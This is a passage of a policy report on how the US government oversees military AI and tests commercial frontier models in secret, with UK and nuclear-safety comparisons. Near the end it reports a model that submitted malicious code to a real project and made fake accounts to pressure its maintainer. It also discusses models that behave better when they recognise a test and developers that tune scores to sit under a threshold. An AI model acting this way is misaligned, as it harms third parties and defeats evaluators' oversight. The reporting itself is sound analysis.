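The Defense Department had used the term "Responsible AI" to describe its limits on itself. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy under which, GAO reports, the term also includes using models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Usage policies are an AI company's rules about what customers may not do with its models. Hegseth said in a speech that month that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment".

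Directive 3000.09, on autonomous weapons, is stricter but covers much less. Its 2023 version defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. Designers must allow people to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". For most such weapons, three senior defense officials must approve the project before development, and three must approve it again before use. In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary can waive this senior review but not the legal review. All these reviewers work for the department. Software that only recommends targets to a human falls outside the senior review, even if the human accepts nearly every recommendation.

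The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Donald Trump signed on June 5, gave the secretary 90 days to update that directive. It also replaced the Biden administration's *National Security Memorandum/NSM-25* (2024) and its associated guidance. A framework that accompanied the 2024 memo had banned some uses of AI, required agencies to test and monitor high-impact systems, and let an agency's chief AI officer waive those requirements.

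Trump's memo is more general. It requires agencies to adopt only AI that is reliable and controllable, forbids unlawful surveillance, and holds commanders and agency heads accountable for protecting civil liberties. The privacy group EPIC objects in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI* that the memo gives agencies little information on how to protect those liberties. The memo left the details to a separate governance policy, which was also due within 90 days and was supposed to include reporting requirements.

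The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* notes that the memo makes the military chain of command, rather than outside regulators, accountable for AI. Similarly, the Pentagon's 1953 policy on human experiments had each service secretary approve his own service's research. Clear lines of command can help investigators find out who made a bad decision, but they do not provide a reviewer whose duties differ from those of the people who want the system.

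### Waivers and secret rules

The Biden administration's waivers let agencies skip safety practices, whereas those in Trump's memo let agencies keep working with suppliers they would otherwise have to drop. The White House directed agencies to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against the memo's policies. Under one of those policies, no company may have the ability to disable an AI system that troops depend on, or to materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval.

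An agency head who still needs such a company can set up a process for granting exceptions of up to a year. The head must report each exception in writing within 30 days to the president's assistants for science and technology and for national security affairs. The memo does not require anyone to tell Congress or the public.

The memo also ordered a classified annex on "sensitive national security issues". Like the Pentagon's 1953 consent policy, the annex can contain rules that the people they protect cannot invoke, although this time the public knows the document is supposed to exist. The public text defines "AI incident response" but never uses the term. The drafters may have needed the definition for the annex or left it in by mistake. The public text does not show whether an agency must report an AI system's failure to anyone.

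### Ten projects under audit

GAO's study is the best public evidence of how the department applies its own guidance. According to *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a summary by the news site Bot Mutiny, GAO surveyed ten parts of the department: the five armed services, the commands for cyber and special operations, the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency and the Defense Intelligence Agency. Each answered questions about one AI project, such as automatic target recognition or AI agents.

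The answers, as reported in EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026), were mixed:

| Subject | Answers from the ten components |
|---|---|
| Written requirements for the project | Four said none matched the Responsible AI tenets |
| Continuous monitoring of the system's outputs after deployment | Seven expected it, three did not know |
| Risks of using the system in operations | Six had identified some, four had not |
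| Oversight bodies | Nine had set them up in guidance or started to |
| Oversight activities | Seven had taken steps to set them up in guidance |

Contractors need written requirements to know what to build, and testers need them to know what to check. If nobody has specified how often a target-recognition model may mistake a bus for a tank, a tester who finds that it does so once in fifty attempts cannot say whether it has failed. Most components had created or planned a committee of some kind, but four of the ten projects had no relevant requirement for such a committee to enforce.

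Czyz told NPR that some projects were at an early stage, so an official who did not know about monitoring may have meant that nobody had decided yet. The four who had identified no operational risks may also have been describing early projects. If they were not, their answers are more worrying than those of the six who had found risks, since any system used in war carries some.

A sample of ten projects can show that these gaps exist, but not how common they are. If four of ten randomly chosen projects had lacked matching requirements, the true share across the department could plausibly have been about 12 to 74 percent. GAO did not choose its projects at random, so even that range doesn't apply, and it warned readers not to generalize. The department had reported 378 AI projects by February 2026, and officials thought the real number was probably higher.

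It is also unclear whether any of the ten projects was classified. The sample included two intelligence agencies, which do much of their work in secret. The Marine Corps responded that Responsible AI tools were not available in the classified environment, according to Bot Mutiny. This might describe the project in the survey or a more general problem, but it suggests that at least some people building secret systems lack tools that colleagues on unclassified projects can use. The survey did not cover the CIA, which is not part of the Defense Department.

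The survey ran from June 12 to August 14, 2025, before Hegseth's strategy and Trump's memo, so the answers mostly describe how officials applied the older guidance. GAO did, however, update its project summaries through March 2026.

### An office with three people

The Responsible AI Working Council, set up in 2021 as the department's main forum for coordinating this work, did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. That gap covered most of 2025 up to the end of the survey. Officials attributed it to other work, including a toolkit for generative AI. Four components told GAO that they had problems during the gap that collaboration would have helped with. The Air Force, for example, struggled to learn from other components' practices while building its own oversight structure. The council is meeting again but still has no charter, and GAO thinks it could lapse again.

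The Responsible AI Division inside the CDAO was also short of staff. A 2023 memo authorized ten positions, including an AI ethicist, but only three were filled in February 2026, or one for every 126 reported projects. Officials thought they were unlikely to fill the rest during a reorganization. The components do most of the project review, but officials in the survey said access to more expertise would help them. By April, 29 of the plan's 64 lines of effort were still unfinished.

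The shortage goes beyond one office. In an earlier report, GAO recommended that the Pentagon assign someone to finish defining its AI workforce and identifying which staff belong to it. That recommendation was still open in May 2026.

Independence may have suffered too. The CDAO began in 2022 as a merger of four organizations, according to a partly redacted evaluation by the DoD Inspector General (2024). It reported to the deputy secretary of defense until August 2025, when it began reporting to the under secretary for research and engineering, whose main job is to develop new technology. The people who oversee responsible use now answer to an official with a strong interest in rapid adoption. The CDAO had always both promoted adoption and overseen responsible use, so the move did not create this conflict, but it put the office further from the top of the department.

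GAO recommended that the department create a charter for the council and act on staffing, and the department agreed by email. NPR reported that the department had done neither by October 22.

### A request for fewer refusals

Much of the AI that these offices oversee comes from commercial companies. In *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, Biddle (2026) reported for The Intercept that OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic agreed in 2025 to develop military prototypes of their models, and that the Pentagon sought in 2026 to extend the agreements to classified networks. The Intercept obtained contract documents through a freedom-of-information lawsuit.

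OpenAI's original contract was worth up to $200 million over two years. An update to it, labeled P00003, included a request for a version of OpenAI's technology with "minimal refusal rates". A refusal rate is the share of requests that a model declines. A document signed by OpenAI and the government on February 6, 2026, indicates that OpenAI accepted an expanded version of P00003 that day.

OpenAI denies agreeing to the clause. Its spokesperson said the Pentagon had proposed the wording in a draft, OpenAI had rejected it, and the final contract does not include it. The Pentagon also called the document a draft. But The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and none of the documents it received was marked as a draft. A Justice Department lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed version, then told The Intercept a few hours later to disregard that confirmation while the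 Pentagon investigated.

The documents are good evidence that the Pentagon asked for such a model, but they do not show whether OpenAI agreed to supply one. Even with the contract, outsiders could not be sure which version was in force, and the government's own lawyer seems to have been unsure too.

There is a reasonable case for fewer refusals, since a model trained for the public may decline to discuss how a bomb damages a bridge, which is a normal question for a military engineer. But refusals are also a crude automatic check on misuse, and the refusal rate alone does not show which requests the model declines. Suppose a model refuses 40 of every 1,000 requests. Retraining it to answer them would do little harm if all 40 are ordinary engineering questions. But if 10 are requests to track political protesters, a contract that rewards the lowest possible refusal rate would push the company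 to remove those refusals too. A better clause would list the types of request the model should answer and the types it should refuse, and let someone other than the customer test both.

### What a supplier can see

When an AI company runs a model on its own public service, users' requests pass through its computers, so it can log them, scan the logs for misuse and suspend accounts. On a classified network, the requests may themselves be secret. Analysts' questions about a missile site, for instance, would reveal what their agency was looking for. The company can see such logs only if the government grants security clearances to some of the company's employees and agrees that they need to know what the logs contain.

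Incidents raise the same problem. Suppose a model mistranslates an intercepted message and an analyst reports the error. A cleared company engineer may be able to examine the exchange but cannot describe it to the uncleared safety researchers who trained the model. The engineer could invent a message that causes the same mistake and send it to them instead. The researchers could then fix the fault, but they would not learn how often it had happened or whether anyone had acted on the bad translation.

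How much information a company receives depends largely on its contract, and the government heavily redacted the OpenAI document it released. Trump's memo encourages agencies to form partnerships with AI companies that may include joint red-team exercises and help with vetting staff. These partnerships could give cleared company employees a larger role, but the memo presents the partnerships as a way to protect the companies' technology, not to monitor how agencies use it.

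The government also lacks some information about the models it uses. An Air Force respondent to GAO's survey complained that industry partners' proprietary models lacked transparency about their data, algorithms or other characteristics, according to Bot Mutiny. On a classified network, then, the government may know how people use a model but not how the company built it, and the company may be unable to see that use. A reviewer would need information about both the model's development and its use.

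### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows what can happen when a supplier tries to keep some control over how the military uses its AI. The Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, began using Anthropic's model Claude in military operations in 2024, according to a court order reprinted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Anthropic had loosened its usual terms for national security work but still prohibited two uses, "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans".

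*Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) describes how the conflict grew, based on the court's opinion. In January 2026 Hegseth told the department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On February 24 he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company three days to accept that language. Anthropic refused on February 26. On March 3 Hegseth formally determined that Claude presented a significant supply chain risk, and three days later the department's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days.

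The department's reasons came mostly from a memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary to whom the CDAO now reports. He cited Anthropic's refusal to allow all lawful uses of Claude and its ability to alter the model's safeguards and weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. He also wrote that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad, which made him doubt whether Anthropic would keep its software working. According to media reports in the court record, the company had raised concerns with Palantir, a defense contractor, about the role of Anthropic's technology in the January 3 capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding and said it had no back door or remote "kill switch".

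Officials used two laws against Anthropic, and the courts have split. According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the government told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products permanently and barred defense contractors from doing any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military. The court called the record behind these actions "slim", and on August 27 it set aside the supply chain risk designation made under one of the laws. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the judge found the Pentagon had illegally punished Anthropic for criticizing the department's views on AI.

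The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the other designation by two votes to one on September 25. In April, it had refused to suspend the designation after weighing the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing the military's AI supply during a war, as quoted in Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In September, the majority accepted that Anthropic meant well but held that a supplier can be a risk without a bad motive, because the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The lack of a kill switch did little to help Anthropic's case, because the company shapes Claude's behavior whenever it trains a new version, and the department could not be expected to keep using old ones. The majority also concluded that the department had excluded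 Anthropic for rejecting a contract term, not for its opinions on AI safety.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law was aimed at deceptive acts such as sabotage, not at a contractor that openly enforces restrictions on its product. She warned that under the majority's reading, whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

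On October 13 Anthropic asked for a rehearing, including by the full court, arguing that the ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The request was still pending on November 20, when Morse wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would probably take the case. He cited three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit had reversed rulings that favored the executive. For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems.

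### Whether a supplier can be a reviewer

Anthropic had some advantages that reviewers in earlier cases lacked. It understood the technology better than its customer did, and it could afford to lose the contract. Its two prohibitions worked like an advance veto, so it could object to a whole class of secret projects without hearing about each one.

The AEC's isotope reviewers could enforce a veto because the commission controlled the supply of isotopes and customers had no other source. Anthropic controls only Claude, and the Pentagon already had agreements with three of Anthropic's competitors. A supplier's refusal can delay a project and force officials to defend their plans in public, but it can't stop a use that another capable supplier will accept.

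There is also a good argument that companies should not have this power. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* describes the group's brief supporting the government, which argued that officials accountable to the president and the public must decide how to conduct a war. The group says a supplier that can withhold critical technology puts soldiers at risk, even if it does not intend sabotage. Nobody elected Anthropic, and another company might use the same power to protect its profits or a foreign market.

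This argument applies to a company that vetoes military decisions, but not to one that only asks questions and reports faults. An engineer who warns that a model cannot recognize vehicles in fog leaves the decision to the commander. But the department counted an executive's questions about one operation among its reasons for calling the company a risk. Other suppliers may decide it is safer not to ask how the military uses their models. Trump's order to drop companies that repeatedly depart from his policies gives them another reason for caution.

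A supplier would be a poor sole reviewer of its own model, even if the government welcomed its questions. It has an interest in believing that the model works, and it may never see classified results showing otherwise. It would be more useful providing technical information to a reviewer who had access to the classified uses and no stake in selling the model.

### What outsiders cannot observe

Much of this field remains hidden, including some basic facts:

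| Question | What is public | What outsiders cannot check |
|---|---|---|
| How many AI projects are there? | A Pentagon count of 378, probably too low | The full list, including secret projects |
| What rules apply? | The tenets, the 2023 directive and Trump's memo | Any rules in the classified annex |
| Who has an exception for a supplier? | Who can grant one, and for how long | Which companies have one, unless officials disclose it |
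| What did the companies agree to? | Some contract documents | Terms that the government has redacted |
| How do agencies use the models in secret? | Occasional press reports and court records | Logs, refusals, errors and the harm they cause |
| Does review change anything? | A survey of ten projects | How often reviewers stop or change a classified project |

Classification explains only part of this. GAO noted in a separate study of generative AI that the Defense Department is exempt from the inventory of AI uses that other federal agencies must submit. Congress or the White House could require the department to list its unclassified projects and report a yearly total for the secret ones, along with the number that reviewers rejected or changed. The Energy Department's old lists of secret research on human subjects show that an agency can release this kind of information without describing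 the work.

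## Government testing of commercial AI models in secret

Some secrecy about the Pentagon's own AI projects is unsurprising, but in 2026 the government also began to hide how it tests models that companies sell to the public. Outsiders can still test many of these models themselves, but they cannot check the government's tests.

### Testing before the secrecy

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small unit of the Commerce Department, had done much of the government's testing. Its partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI date from 2024 and continued in 2026 on revised terms, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). On May 5, 2026, CAISI's parent agency, NIST, announced similar deals with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

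By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on advanced models that companies had not yet released. Developers often gave it versions with safeguards reduced or removed. A model that refuses to write attack software may still be able to write it, and a tester who sees only refusals cannot tell what the model would produce if someone got around the safeguards. Staff from other agencies could take part, and the agreements allowed for testing in classified environments. NIST said the agreements supported voluntary improvements to products, but it gave no example of a model that a developer had changed because of a test.

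CAISI's responsibilities are not codified in law, as Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out, so the administration could change them without asking Congress.

### The June order

In April 2026 Anthropic said that its new Mythos model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it was too dangerous to release publicly, KQ2 reports. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent worried about what Mythos could do to the financial sector, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026).

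President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on June 2. It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to develop a "classified benchmarking process" for the hacking abilities of AI models. A benchmark is a set of test tasks that testers use to compare models. The process also determines the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director makes that designation after consulting several other officials.

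The same agencies had to design a voluntary framework for developers. Under it, a company can ask whether a model it is building is covered, and can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", which the company and the government select together. The partners get the model early so that they can find and fix weaknesses in important systems before attackers do. The order does not authorize mandatory licensing or approval of new models.

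The order does not mention CAISI. The lead agencies had to consult the Commerce Department, through the director of NIST, but the order lists neither among those the NSA's director consults about designations. The benchmark also covers only hacking, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was mediocre at breaking into computers would not become a covered model.

Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used a stronger tool than a voluntary framework. It sent Anthropic a directive that led the company to suspend worldwide access to two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, within ninety minutes. The directive relied on an export-control power that the government had never used to control access to an AI model, according to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), which began a lawsuit over the framework. Officials were concerned that people could get around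 the models' safeguards, according to KQ2. The department lifted the controls on June 30. White House officials also asked OpenAI to limit its most advanced model to government-approved partners, according to KQ2.

### CAISI stops publishing

That month the *Wall Street Journal* reported, citing unnamed sources, that officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies carried out the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relays the *Journal*'s story and describes a fight inside the White House over who should review the most powerful models and how much the public should see.

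Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, objected in a letter to the national cyber director and the director of the White House science office. His office published the letter on June 30 in *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026). Budd supported the NSA's work on cybersecurity and asked only that CAISI publish "to the extent possible". His main concern was American competitiveness. CAISI had published research on security weaknesses in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and that research helped businesses avoid unsafe products. He thought open findings also helped American researchers build better tests.

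CAISI's director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*. By November 8 the unit had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It still had no permanent director and had not resumed publishing, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News.

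Two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the AP that the unit's leaders had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political staff could soften or suppress findings that the AI industry dislikes. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the unit more influence and money. The story gives no example of an altered finding, but while CAISI publishes nothing, outsiders would struggle to detect one.

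### Sixty withheld pages

On August 3 an unnamed White House official said the voluntary framework was finished. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the administration would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. The official acknowledged that the framework was not classified, but said this did not mean the administration would "broadcast" it to everyone. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against authoritarian government, says officials had shared it with a select group of AI companies.

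The group filed freedom-of-information requests with four agencies on August 7 and sued them on September 1. By mid-September it had received 132 pages, nearly all of them redacted. They revealed little except that two senior technology officials had taken part in the discussions, according to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026).

Protect Democracy then narrowed its request to four subjects. It wanted the text of the framework, the identities of the trusted partners, the legal authority for the program, and the terms on which companies could join GOLD EAGLE, a government clearinghouse for fixing software vulnerabilities that the order had also called for. The government replied on October 30 with a letter and an index, which Protect Democracy posted online. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026)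 summarizes them. The government had found 30 records, 60 pages in all, and withheld every page:

| Records | Pages | Grounds for withholding |
|---|---|---|
| The voluntary framework, dated July 31 | 7 | National security, a 2015 cybersecurity law, and privileged government communications |
| A draft executive order on AI security, dated May 24 | 7 | Privileged government communications |
| 28 messages to AI companies identifying trusted partners, dated June 25 to September 17 | 46 | National security, the 2015 law, and confidential business information |

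The government refused despite a September agreement between the two sides, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. As of November 6, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the government's grounds.

The index shows that officials told companies about trusted partners on June 25, five weeks before the date on the framework. They were therefore deciding who would get early access to powerful models before they had finished the rules for doing so. The index lists no terms for joining GOLD EAGLE, so either the agencies did not find them or nobody had written them down.

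### Classified or merely unpublished

Until October, the classified material was fairly easy to separate from the rest. The benchmark and the threshold were classified, while the framework was an ordinary government document that officials preferred not to publish. Protect Democracy relied on this distinction in its complaint, saying it wanted only the procedures, terms and participants, not classified information.

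Whether a document is classified affects who can read and discuss it. An official or company employee who reveals classified information may lose a clearance or face prosecution. Someone who passes on an unclassified document may break a confidentiality agreement or anger the White House, but usually runs less legal risk. Congressional staff and AI company safety researchers who lack clearances can read an unclassified framework.

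But classification also imposes duties on officials, such as setting a date or event for declassification and not using secrecy to hide mistakes. These duties do not apply when officials withhold information without classifying it.

In August an official said the framework was unclassified. But the October letter's first ground for withholding it was the exemption for national security information, which applies only to properly classified information. The official may have been mistaken, or may have meant that most of the framework was unclassified. Officials may also have classified it later. The executive order on classification lets them classify a document after someone has requested it, but only one document at a time and with a senior official's involvement. If they classified the framework this way, a judge could ask who made the decision and when.

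Bot Mutiny reports that the government argued disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause "grave damage to national security". The wording for Top Secret is slightly stronger, "exceptionally grave damage", so the phrase does not show how highly officials classified the framework. If the framework was already classified when they showed it to companies, the people who read it should have had clearances.

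The other grounds also fit some records better than others. The privilege for internal deliberation normally protects advice that officials give before a decision, so it is easier to apply to a draft order than to a finished framework. The government also invoked a separate privilege for presidential communications, which can protect final documents. But a document is harder to treat as an internal communication after the government has shown it to private companies. The 2015 cybersecurity law protects threat information that companies share with the government, and it is not obvious how that would cover seven pages of the government's own rules.

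### Reasons for secrecy

The government has a good case for hiding the benchmark's tasks. If the tasks leaked, developers could train models on them, and a high score would no longer show much about a model's general ability. Some tasks may also involve real, unfixed vulnerabilities. Mythos makes this concern more serious because it suggests a commercial model can find such flaws faster than system owners can fix them.

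The case for hiding the threshold is weaker. A developer who knew the threshold might adjust a model to score just below it, for instance by making it perform worse on hacking tests than it would for a customer. But large developers can probably work out roughly where the threshold is. Suppose a company's own tests give three successive models scores of 40, 55 and 70 percent, and the NSA designates only the last two. If the company's tests resemble the NSA's, the threshold probably corresponds to a score between 40 and 55 percent. A company with only one model would learn much less, so secrecy hides the threshold better from small companies and the public than from large developers.

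Officials also have reason to withhold the names of some trusted partners. The government says it took the names from confidential customer lists that companies submitted for national security purposes. If a list showed which banks were using a new model to find their own weaknesses, attackers could concentrate on the others. But early access is commercially valuable, and without the names, outsiders can't check whether officials favored their friends. The government could publish the criteria for choosing partners without naming any partners.

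None of this explains why the government needs to withhold the whole framework. It could remove the threshold and any technical details and release the rest, including the review steps, the deadlines and what happens when a company disagrees. The freedom-of-information law requires agencies to release any part of a document that they can reasonably separate from the exempt parts. The government says none of the 60 pages contains a part that can be reasonably separated.

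### Errors nobody outside can find

Protect Democracy's lead counsel, Deana El-Mallawany, told Marcus that secrecy would lead to "mistakes that could be avoided with greater transparency". A choice that looks minor can determine the outcome of an AI test. Suppose a model has a 20 percent chance of breaking into a practice network on each attempt. It will score about 20 percent if the testers allow one attempt per network, but about 89 percent if they allow ten independent attempts and count any success. With a threshold of 50 percent, the model would be covered only under the second method. Real attackers can often try again, so outside experts would probably object to allowing only one attempt if they knew about it.

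The NSA has skilled hackers who may notice such problems themselves. The order also lets officials share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so a developer might see a mistake and complain. But developers are most likely to complain about tests that make their models look too dangerous. They have less reason to report a test that underestimates a model's risks, which is the more dangerous error for everyone else.

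The complaint contrasts this with how OpenAI and outside evaluators handled the July incident in which OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems. About six weeks later, OpenAI published a 37-page technical report on what had happened and why its safeguards had failed. On the same day, METR and Redwood Research published their own analysis, based on about 1,300 transcripts of the AI agents' actions. Other developers could use these reports to look for similar weaknesses in their own test environments, but they cannot find out whether the government's framework tests for this kind of failure or whether their fixes match what the government wants.

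### Large firms and legal authority

Critics also say that the secrecy favors large companies. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that a coalition of groups from the left and right wants the government to publish the framework, and that open-source developers were largely left out of the preview. A company that has read the rules can plan a release around a 30-day review, while a competitor that hasn't may learn only at the last minute that its model might be covered. Protect Democracy adds that excluded companies can't find out why they were excluded or what they are missing.

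Officials had good reason to consult the largest companies first, because those companies build the models most likely to cross the threshold. The reviews may also delay their products but not those of smaller competitors. These reasons could justify showing the framework to the large companies first, but not keeping it from everyone else for months after it was finished.

The government has not publicly identified a statute that authorizes the framework. In its October reply, the only record it identified on the subject was the draft executive order from May, which includes discussion between the national cyber director's office and Justice Department lawyers about legal authority. It withheld that too. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) argues that the executive branch, without legal authority or congressional oversight, is choosing which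 companies can release their products.

That claim is too strong if the program is as voluntary as the order describes, since officials usually don't need a special law to ask a company for help. The legal question becomes more serious if companies that refuse can expect trouble. In June, Anthropic lost access to its market for its newest models, and the Pentagon had already labeled the company a supply chain risk. The framework did not exist yet, so neither action punished a refusal to join it, but a company deciding whether to volunteer would probably consider both.

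### What Britain published

The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute, another government body, also tests the hacking abilities of frontier models. It publishes many of its findings, even when they reflect badly on its own work.

In July 2026, the institute was testing Claude Mythos 5 with internet access and without its usual cyber safeguards when the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute described the incident in October in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* and reported that it had caused no harm. When its researchers replayed the scenario, telling the model that its target was a real person unconnected to the test did not make it attack less often. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also said more often that they were being tested.

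People outside the institute could see from the report that the safeguards had been off, so they had reason not to assume that customers' versions would behave the same way. They could also ask why the institute had left a model in that condition connected to the internet. And they could question the result about newer models, which may have behaved better only because they recognized the test. If the institute had published only the lower attack rate, readers would have had no reason to suspect that the models had recognized the test.

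They could also compare the institute's account with that of the developer, Anthropic, which published its own assessment the same month and called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". The institute and Anthropic had different interests as tester and developer, and each could have publicly corrected the other.

If the same thing happened during a classified American test, cleared investigators might examine it just as carefully. But the maintainer of the software project might never learn who had attacked it, and other laboratories might make the same mistake with their own internet connections.

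The British example has limits because the institute chooses what to publish, and outsiders do not know what it has held back. It is part of a government department, so a future minister might be able to stop its reports, as American officials reportedly stopped CAISI's. CAISI also receives only $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the institute's budget according to ABC News, so it might publish less even if it were free to publish everything. But its smaller budget does not explain why CAISI, which had been publishing reports, stopped in the month the president signed a new order.

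### The five conditions in both countries

The two governments' arrangements are more similar before a test than after it:

| Condition | American testing since June 2026 | UK AI Security Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Depends on developers coming forward | Depends largely on developers' cooperation |
| Access | Up to 30 days with a covered model; CAISI has often tested models without full safeguards | Has tested at least one advanced model with cyber safeguards off |
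| Independence | Separate from developers, but close to the White House and intelligence agencies | Separate from developers, but part of a government department |
| Authority | No licensing power under the order, but the government has used export controls | No known power to block a release |
| Later account | No public reports from CAISI, and the framework is secret | Public reports, including one on its own failed test |

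Commercial models are easier to notice than most secret programs because companies usually announce them eventually, but the government may still learn of them too late. A developer has to ask whether its model is covered, and a small company that does not know the threshold may not realize it should ask. Models that a company uses only internally are even harder for outsiders to notice, and the July incident at OpenAI showed that these can cause damage too.

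Both governments' testers are independent of the companies in that they do not sell the models, but they still need the companies' goodwill, because a developer that dislikes a finding can be less helpful next time. The NSA also breaks into foreign computer systems and defends American ones. This work makes it a knowledgeable tester, but it also makes a model that is exceptionally good at hacking valuable to the agency, which might want early access for reasons unrelated to public safety.

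The Pentagon's secret consent policy of 1953 failed because many researchers apparently never saw it. Secret rules could fail for a different reason here. At least some AI companies have read the framework, so they can follow it and complain if officials do not, but the people who would suffer from a badly tested model, such as bank customers or hospital patients, cannot do either.

The American government has more power to act on what it finds. If a British test showed a model was dangerous, the institute could warn the developer, ministers and the public. The US Commerce Department has shown it can get a model withdrawn worldwide in ninety minutes. It could use that power to prevent a disaster, or to withdraw a safe product because of a faulty test. In either case, customers would know the model was gone, but they could not examine the test or the standard behind the decision.

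## Outside reviewers with clearances

The government can let outsiders review secret work by giving them clearances. Clinton's 1997 rules put one outside member on each review board. Other American bodies have used cleared outsiders to judge whole secret programs, mostly in nuclear weapons and surveillance. AI companies have recently begun giving outside evaluators similar access to company secrets.

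### Three physicists and the warheads

In the spring of 1990, the American nuclear weapons laboratories recommended that the Air Force stop loading the short-range SRAM-A missile onto bombers standing ready on runways. They also wanted urgent changes to nuclear artillery shells in Europe. Energy Department officials told a Senate committee that all the weapons were now safe, but testimony from the directors of the three laboratories undercut this assurance, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Warhead Safety Problems Cited* (1990).

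The House Armed Services Committee then appointed its own panel of three physicists. Its chairman, Sidney Drell of Stanford, had advised the government on security for decades. John Foster had run the Livermore weapons laboratory and later the Pentagon's research, and Charles Townes had won a Nobel Prize for work that led to the laser. They could study secret designs but could not order changes. The committee published their findings as *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (1990).

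A nuclear warhead contains ordinary explosive packed around plutonium. If a fire or crash sets off the explosive, it can scatter the plutonium, and in some designs it might also cause a nuclear explosion. By 1990 designers had an explosive that was much harder to set off by accident, but only about a quarter of American warheads contained it. New computer calculations had also shown that the risk of an accidental nuclear explosion was higher for some warheads than experts had believed.

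The hardest finding to act on concerned the W88, the Navy's newest warhead, which still used the older explosive. On the Trident II missile, the warheads sat around a rocket motor whose propellant could detonate. If a crew dropped a missile while loading a submarine, the motor might explode and set off the explosive in the warheads.

The SRAM-A was easier to deal with. Drell, Foster and Townes (1990) note in *Nuclear Warhead Safety*, an extract from their report, that the government had already temporarily removed it from alert bombers. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush took the bombers off alert and ordered the elimination of nuclear artillery shells. He was responding mainly to the decline of the Soviet Union, so the panel deserves only part of the credit. By 1995 the Los Alamos Study Group judged in *Nuclear Weapons Safety* that the panel's concerns were mostly resolved, partly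 because the military had retired older weapons. The group campaigns for disarmament, so it had a reason to argue that no new warhead designs were needed.

But the Navy kept the W88, which still contains the older type of explosive. Replacing it would have been expensive and might have required underground nuclear tests, which the United States stopped in 1992. After the panel reported, it had no continuing role that would let it press the Navy for an answer.

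### A permanent board for nuclear sites

In 1988, Congress created a more durable reviewer, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board. It examines the plants and laboratories where the Energy Department makes and handles nuclear weapons materials. The president nominates its five members, who must be experts in nuclear safety, and the Senate confirms them. The board can send the energy secretary a formal recommendation, which the secretary must publicly accept or reject, but it cannot fine the department or close a building by itself.

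In 2009, for example, the board warned that a fire after an earthquake at the Los Alamos plutonium building could expose people nearby to far more radiation than the department's guideline allowed. The secretary could not have rejected the board's recommendation without saying so publicly. The department accepted it, reduced the amount of plutonium at risk and strengthened the building.

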